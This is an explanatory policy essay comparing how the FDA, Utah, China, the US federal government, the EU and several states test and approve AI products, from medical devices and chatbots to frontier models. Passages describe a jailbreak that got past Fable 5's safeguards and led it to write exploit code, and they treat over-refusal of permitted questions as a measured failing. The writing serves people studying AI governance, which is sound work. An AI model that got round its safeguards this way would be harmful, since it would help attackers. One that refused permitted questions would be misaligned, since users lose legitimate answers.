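The company then finds that the software is very good at recognising normal X-rays, and wants to let hospitals file these without a radiologist looking at them. This update is outside the plan even if the software's accuracy hasn't changed, because a radiologist would no longer catch its mistakes. The company needs a new submission, and the old nodule marker may not be an acceptable predicate.

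Comparing each update with the originally cleared version stops small losses in performance from adding up. The company also needs new X-rays for each test, or it might eventually find a version that does well on the old ones by chance.

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for planned changes, but under internal control the provider judges its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. IntuitionLabs reports that only 10.2% of the AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Some makers may not expect to change their products much, and others may find it hard to predict what they will want to change.

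### Chatbots and other open-ended products

According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. The agency has, however, cleared products built on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) lists one for chest X-rays. If such a product only reports whether a few named conditions are present, testers can count its errors the same way they count the nodule marker's.

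This becomes much harder if the product writes a full report. If the report could mention any of 300 conditions, testing each on 200 confirmed cases would take up to 60,000 cases, and for rare conditions there might not be 200 available. The software could also describe the nodule correctly but invent a broken rib. Doctors would have to read the reports to find such errors, and there is no obvious predicate to compare the product with.

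A general-purpose chatbot may be sold without any review. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A chatbot that helps people relax before bed is a wellness product, but the same chatbot would probably be a device if its maker advertised it as a treatment for insomnia. Congress has also excluded some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the reasons for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions and left more products outside review.

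The home-care assistant would be a borderline case. Reading a label aloud is hardly a medical claim, but telling a particular patient whether two medicines are safe together is much closer to one. The exclusion for professional software would not apply because the user is a patient.

A rule based on intended use spares the FDA from reviewing every program that someone might ask about a headache, but it also rewards vague claims. A company that promises to help with one disease and tests its chatbot carefully may face a long review, while a company whose chatbot discusses every disease may avoid one by saying it is only for information. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter about broad claims like this.

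The FDA has moved slowly on generative AI devices. In July 2025 it said it would look for ways to label devices on its list of AI-enabled devices that contain foundation models, including language models (AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, but the paper proposed no change in policy.

### Utah's staged entry

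Utah is trying a different approach, in which a product reaches a few patients under close supervision and gets more freedom if it does well. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there of an app that prescribes acne treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the software can prescribe creams and other treatments for the skin. Cases that need other medicine go to a clinician. Nolla says it tested the software on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

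ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software has passed to a clinician. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

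These numbers are small. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate is probably below 3%, and with 500 patients that limit falls to 0.6%. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be about 90%. Sampling can also miss errors. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

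Utah has set stricter limits for another company, Legion. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 prescription renewals before it can move beyond them, and the threshold is 99% for the next 1,000. Legion's software has to check for signs of suicidal thoughts and mania, so its mistakes could be far more serious than prescribing an unsuitable acne cream.

The state's pilot with Doctronic, which also renews prescriptions, shows why the early stages are useful. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended in its first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. Some of their disagreements may have been matters of judgement, but without the first stage, the renewals they disagreed with would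 have gone straight to a pharmacy.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic, and argued that every prescription renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The state replied in the *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the software must pass complicated cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Officials involved licensing board members in Nolla's pilot from the start.

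Michelle Mello of Stanford had also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, as Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which Nolla signed with the state, addresses this by barring Nolla from disclaiming such liability. The agreement relaxes only certain state rules and is not an endorsement. Federal law still applies, including any FDA requirements for the software.

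Staged entry would also suit some products that the FDA reviews, because so many recalls come in the first year. It works best when harm appears quickly and doctors can reverse it. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream will usually know within weeks, and Nolla's second stage lasts at least eight weeks. But if the nodule marker missed a cancer in one of its first 100 patients, the error might go unnoticed until long after the software had moved to the next stage.

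## How does China test chatbots before public release?

In China, a provider must test a chatbot against numerical pass marks before releasing it to the public. The marks cover what the chatbot writes and how often it refuses to answer. By 31 October 2026, China's internet regulator had accepted 1,245 generative AI services under this system.

### Which services have to file?

The duty to file comes from rules that took effect in August 2023. According to AGORA's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules do not define this phrase, but it would almost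 certainly apply to a chatbot open to everyone. The rules exempt firms that use a chatbot only among their own staff and universities that develop one without offering it to the public.

The provider files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Provincial officials pass the file up to the national office, which publishes a filing number if it accepts the service, according to the Guangzhou government's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

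An app that directly calls a model already on the list only has to register with the local office. It must then show users the model's name and number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The home-care assistant's provider could probably take this route in China if the developer of its language model had filed. But if the provider retrained the model on its own medical texts, the assistant might no longer count as calling a filed model, and the provider might have to submit its own filing.

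Officials usually take two to five months to review a newly developed model and two to three months to review a deployment, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Developers can submit a model only after finishing it, so the whole review takes place between completion and release.

On paper, the procedure is a filing, not a licence. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the authorities test models directly, in several rounds, and quotes two scholars who disagree about how the procedure works in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have seen many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, as they would with a licence. Both may be right about different services, since apps built on a filed model can now use a simpler procedure.

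App stores can also keep products off the market. On 31 July 2023, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked permits required under earlier rules, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023).

### The 31 risks

The 2023 rules contain no pass marks. A national committee on cybersecurity standards set them in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, which became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both documents under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies also have a large say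 on the European committee, but the Chinese drafters agreed on numerical pass marks.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. The provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information | 400 |
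| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that are no help | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 870 questions.

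The provider also checks the data it used to train the model. It must reject any source, such as a website, if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, meaning material with any of the first 29 risks. People then inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software inspects at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it inspects must be acceptable.

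### Passing two limits and failing the third

The model must meet three thresholds for its answers. For the first, people and software each judge its replies. The other two use separate sets of questions, with at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer.

| What testers measure | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each |
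| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

Suppose a company has developed a chatbot that helps teenagers with their history homework. Reviewers accept 940 of its 1,000 answers and the software accepts 955, so the chatbot meets the first limit. It meets the second by refusing 291 (97%) of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it fails the third because it refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15 (5%). The company had trained the chatbot to avoid anything that resembled politics, so it refuses to say which ethnic groups live in Yunnan or when the People's Republic was founded.

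The company retrains the chatbot, which now refuses only nine of the questions it should answer. But it refuses 282 of those it should refuse, three short of the required 285. The company has to try again, although with samples of 300, a result this close could be due to chance.

The third limit makes it hard for a chatbot to pass by refusing every awkward question. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way that the authorities find acceptable.

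### What a pass leaves out

Political content carries much more weight in the test than accuracy does. Suppose the home-care assistant's provider filed its own model and wrote 2,000 questions, only 40 of them about the two risks for sensitive services. The assistant could give badly wrong or useless answers to all 40 and still score about 98% if the rest of its answers were acceptable. A chatbot could fail every question about individual rights, including those about danger to health and privacy, and still pass with about 93%, whereas one that failed all 400 questions in the first group would score about 80% and fail. A provider can write more medical questions, but the standard does not require it to.

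The standard requires providers to improve accuracy and reliability, but assessors check this by looking for suitable measures in the technical documents. The standard sets no minimum share of correct answers for ordinary services.

The pass marks also apply to the model's raw output, before any filtering. Users may therefore see far fewer bad answers than a score of 92% suggests, because the provider must also screen what they type and can filter the replies. But the score would not reveal a fault in those filters. The test also doesn't measure how well the product resists deliberate attacks or how it behaves hours into a conversation. The provider must monitor for planted instructions and other attacks, but it doesn't have to report how often they succeed.

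Dangerous abilities receive even less attention. The 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to create biological weapons, but it included no test for these abilities. The 2025 standard omits the instruction. Some answers about weapons or malware might still count as content prohibited by law, but the standard does not require any test questions specifically about either.

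A provider can also make the test too easy. It writes the questions and, under the 2024 document, may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the provider reuses those questions in the assessment, the score can be too high because the model has already been adjusted to handle them. The standard also calls for monthly updates to the questions, which reduce this problem if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

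At least under the 2024 document, a provider that missed a requirement, for example because of a low score, could explain why, describe its plan to meet it and still submit a report concluding that it had "partially met" the requirements. Senior managers, including the firm's legal representative, had to sign the report, so they could not easily claim later that they had not seen it.

### How many services have got through?

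The number of accepted services has grown quickly. The totals for the end of 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
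| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registration has recently become more common than filing. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed filing and 46 apps registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 apps registered.

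Refusals are much harder to count than approvals. The CAC's notice gives the number of services that completed the procedure, but not how many providers applied, failed, gave up or are still waiting for a decision. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the pass rate from it.

Small developers probably gain most from local registration, because someone else has already put the underlying model through the full test. They have fewer models to choose from, however, since the 2024 document requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to use one that has been through filing. A small developer with its own model needs at least 3,000 questions and a list of 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, which it should update every week. It also needs people to read 1,000 answers and inspect thousands of items of training data. A small team could do this tedious work without a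 laboratory.

Foreign companies have more to arrange. Sabio warns in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that filing can affect where they host a product, which Chinese entity operates it and how they design the model. But Apple's AI service completed filing in November for use on tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### New rules for companion chatbots

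A homework chatbot and a virtual girlfriend can pass the same 2,000 questions, although the virtual girlfriend could harm a lonely user in more ways. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* points out that China's earlier rules gave little guidance on virtual companions. Since 15 July 2026, providers have had to follow separate rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), these rules don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational services unless they involve such interaction.

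Providers must assess a companion service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the provincial internet regulator a report describing how the service recognises and responds to a user in crisis, how long people use it, how old they are, and how the provider protects children and older people. The later assessment can also draw on what has happened to real users, which isn't known before launch. The rules set no pass marks for these subjects, so two providers could report very different results and both comply.

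Some limits on the product itself are firmer. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users how long they have been talking. Before listing a companion app, app stores must check that it has completed its assessment and filing. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, so an order to suspend the service would be a greater threat to a large company. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a companion service.

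Another set of rules, in force since March 2026, requires outside experts to recheck the ethics review of some high-risk AI work, including models that can guide public opinion. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that a service does not need this second check if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

### Does the regime make chatbots safer?

China has shown that a government can apply numerical pass marks to large numbers of chatbots. Providers can count refusals and unacceptable answers, officials can process hundreds of files a year, and companies have kept releasing new products under the rules. This weakens the objection that open-ended products vary too much for any common test.

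The filing totals don't show whether users are safer. They would be the same whether the tests had removed the worst chatbots or providers had simply learned to produce the right paperwork. CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often. The standard requires providers to repeat the assessment in-house after an important update, but it does not say that they must send the new results to the CAC.

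Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* identified political content as the government's top priority. After the CAC had approved its first 40 or so models, The Decoder reported an experiment in which people could still get Chinese models to discuss sensitive topics. The experiment is old, and a 90% pass mark allows some failures. Still, if the test missed faults in the area officials care about most, it probably missed others in areas they check less closely.

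The limit on over-refusal is the part of the test most likely to help users everywhere. The test probably also removes some crude discrimination and privacy failures. To find out how many, the CAC could ask filed services and similar models that have never been filed the same unpublished questions, and publish both sets of scores.

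## Should the most capable general-purpose models need approval before release?

With frontier models, governments worry most about dangers such as helping someone break into a bank's computers, which China's pass marks for chatbots do not measure. Product testing starts from an intended purpose, but a model capable enough to pose these dangers doesn't have one, since it may also write sermons, tax returns and video games. Evaluators instead test how much harm a malicious user could do with the model and how well its safeguards would prevent that harm.

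### Testing abilities and safeguards

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful. Evaluators usually switch off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to do it. In an invented example, evaluators give a model 50 programs with known weaknesses, and the government regards any model that can break into 30 of them as dangerous. The model breaks into 24 at first, but 35 with better tools and more time, so evaluators who stopped after the first attempt would have passed a dangerous model.

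A model's safeguards against a danger matter mainly if the model is capable of causing it. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Approving a model would therefore mean little unless the approval also specified the safeguards and the users.

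Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards, and it can be narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour, or universal, unlocking a wide range. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easy the technique is to find.

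Stronger classifiers also block more honest users. Suppose a coding service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them serious attempts at attack. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else would stop 99 attacks and about 20,000 legitimate requests. Many of those legitimate requests would come from people repairing software, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. An authority that approves safeguards has to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

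### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

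The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government helps select these partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners get early access so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

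The order contains no pass mark, no penalty for refusing a preview and no power to stop a release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It is also narrow, because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities and not, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day preview. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. He rejected the description of the order as an "FDA for AI". The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, was less sure that the preview would work. It warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might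 be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

A clear advantage of keeping the benchmark classified is that developers can't train their models on the questions. But a developer also can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration (WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026)).

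### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The government had therefore already received much of the early access that the order envisaged.

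Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

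Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running the same test on the other models. The government did not publish a competing analysis.

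Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is less protection than it may seem, because attackers can keep trying. Anthropic's better argument is that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks routine coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model worse than the original.

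On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had agreed to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests.

No published standard specified which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic pointed out that no frontier model could stay on sale if any successful jailbreak were enough. The Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, would not have justified withdrawal under a standard that required a jailbreak to give attackers a new ability. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

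### OpenAI waits for a green light

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The administration asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to an account of his memo reported in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limited preview began on 26 June. On 8 July news broke that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

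The government then set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which officials and companies look for and repair software vulnerabilities. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites an unnamed source who expected developers to need explicit government approval for the partners that get early access. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen those partners themselves.

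The White House disputes this account. An official told reporters that the administration does not approve releases, that all testing is voluntary, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Quartz (2026).

### Seven pages that the public can't read

The administration confirmed on 3 August that it had finished the framework on schedule, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day it met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the framework. It does not plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology,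 as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's case. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records described in the government's index, including a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

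There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since its questions might show attackers which weaknesses to look for. The reason for keeping the deadlines, confidentiality rules or appeals process secret is less clear. Secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the discussions, and most smaller and open-source developers did not.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the Trump administration already licenses models in practice. He made the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare (Conner, 2026). In his view, the government's steps together created a licence, though none did so alone. The government set the standard, influenced who got early access and determined when the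 public could have the models. OpenAI agreed to wait two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary.

Some of the administration's allies on AI policy agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, describes the order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence.

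The administration is right that the order itself does not require developers to wait, and one that released a covered model without a preview would break no rule in it. Under true approval regulation, a product stays off the market until the authority approves it, and nothing published shows that every frontier release now works that way. But the events of June show that the government can remove a model after release, and that this power makes its requests before release hard to refuse.

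Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. The Commerce Department instead relied on existing export controls. These concern access by foreigners, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the dispute ended without a court ruling on the order.

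Developers now face the main drawback of licensing, uncertainty about whether they may sell, without its usual protections. Companies that apply to the FDA know what kind of evidence to send, receive a decision with reasons, and can appeal.

### What Europe, the states and Britain require

No other major Western government requires developers to get its approval before releasing a frontier model. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

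Developers can follow the EU's 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must set in advance the level of risk it will accept, test the model, and not proceed if the risk is higher. It normally sends the EU's AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

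The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply to its report. Since 2 August 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to demand information from a developer, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, a weakness this arrangement shares with the draft European standard on risk management. But the AI Office can challenge that level, and the rules developers must follow are public.

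In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is narrower, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

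Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines how California is putting the law into practice. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies are supposed to verify their claims. Carnegie's researchers found that basic choices still matter a great deal, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The contributors know the system well, but some are no longer outsiders to it, having since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services.

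SB 53 is weak on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Officials depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a developer published a careful framework but tested badly, the state might learn of it only after an accident.

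New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law. That version takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models before release if developers agree to provide access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A voluntary system can start quickly and lets testers work closely with a developer's engineers. But the developer decides how much time and access the testers get, and it can release the model regardless of what they find.

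| Regime | What a developer must do by release | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the AI Office if it follows the code | Test, fine, restrict or withdraw |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessment | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
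| Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | Test if the developer agrees |
| US federal government | Nothing under the June order | Preview if the developer agrees, and use export controls |

### What would an approval system look like?

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made an influential case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly once someone copies or publishes them. They called for safety standards, reporting to regulators and a way to enforce the standards, and they discussed licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. Most of the standards they proposed have since entered the European code or the state laws, but licensing has not.

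In the same year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked at what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. Its paper *Safe before sale* recommended that developers should have to prove their models are safe, instead of regulators having to prove them dangerous. Regulators would need direct access to the evidence and enough money and expertise to understand it. They would also keep monitoring models after release.

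Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed approval system that would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval twice, first before large-scale training and again before deployment. For the first approval, it might have to show that nobody can steal the model and that training would stop if certain abilities appeared. For the second, it would submit test results for the finished model. The regulator would continue to monitor the model in use.

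Salvador also warns that a developer might deploy a model without permission, that the regulator might not know what to require, and that tests might be unreliable. The system also needs to exempt obviously safe models early and avoid excessive paperwork for the rest. The dispute over Fable 5 two years later was mainly about what to require, because officials and Anthropic had no agreed measure of when a jailbreak was serious.

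A 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment, and would fine those that deploy without complying at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen.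 Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

Giving regulators the power to block a release is weaker than requiring their approval. It resembles the American drug law of 1938, under which a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. If officials are slow or understaffed, a blocking power lets dangerous models through, whereas an approval requirement holds safe ones back. Releasing a dangerous model is the worse mistake if it could help disable a power grid, but for nearly all other models, holding back a safe one is worse. This is a reason to require approval only for models above a high threshold of dangerous ability.

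### Does the drug model fit?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that governments can simply copy drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they point out that the FDA knows it is approving a particular molecule at a particular dose. But a frontier model comes in several versions, and its developer changes the safeguards while customers retrain it or connect it to tools. Regulators could approve one combination and find that most people use another.

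Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest a partial answer, which is to approve a model together with its safeguards and permitted users. Developers could agree on routine changes with the regulator in advance, as medical device makers do with the FDA. Adding a classifier that blocks more attacks might require only a notice, while removing one would require a new approval. This approach would not address cases where a customer makes an approved model dangerous by combining it with other software.

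Carpenter and Ezell also argue that regulators face deep uncertainty about harm from AI. In a drug trial, doctors can compare the rate of heart attacks in patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. Regulators can't make that kind of comparison for AI, because nobody can run a trial in which half the world gets a new model, and the worst harms have never happened. Advocates of approval reply that uncertainty is a reason to check before release. That is a persuasive argument for testing models, but it doesn't tell an official when to approve one. Tests can show that a model fails to complete known steps in a cyberattack, but they can't rule out dangers no one has thought of, so an authority that required such proof would never approve any model.

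A drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, so a trial with 300 volunteers limits the damage. A model can harm people who have never used it, and stolen or published copies can spread. Responsibility for a model is also divided among the developer, cloud companies, app makers and users. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests, which would make approval more workable. They do not conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA had required evidence of safety for 24 years before it gained full control over clinical trials.

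Giving trusted partners early access to a model is the closest equivalent to a drug trial. If 50 companies use the model to search their own software for weaknesses, they learn how capable it is and can repair the weaknesses before everyone else gets the model. They are unlikely to learn much about misuse, because they have no reason to use the model as a criminal would.

### Free speech and political pressure

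Computer code and text can be protected speech in the United States, and courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. A developer could argue that an approval requirement for a language model is such a law. The Supreme Court has not decided when that argument would succeed. A rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions in its output.

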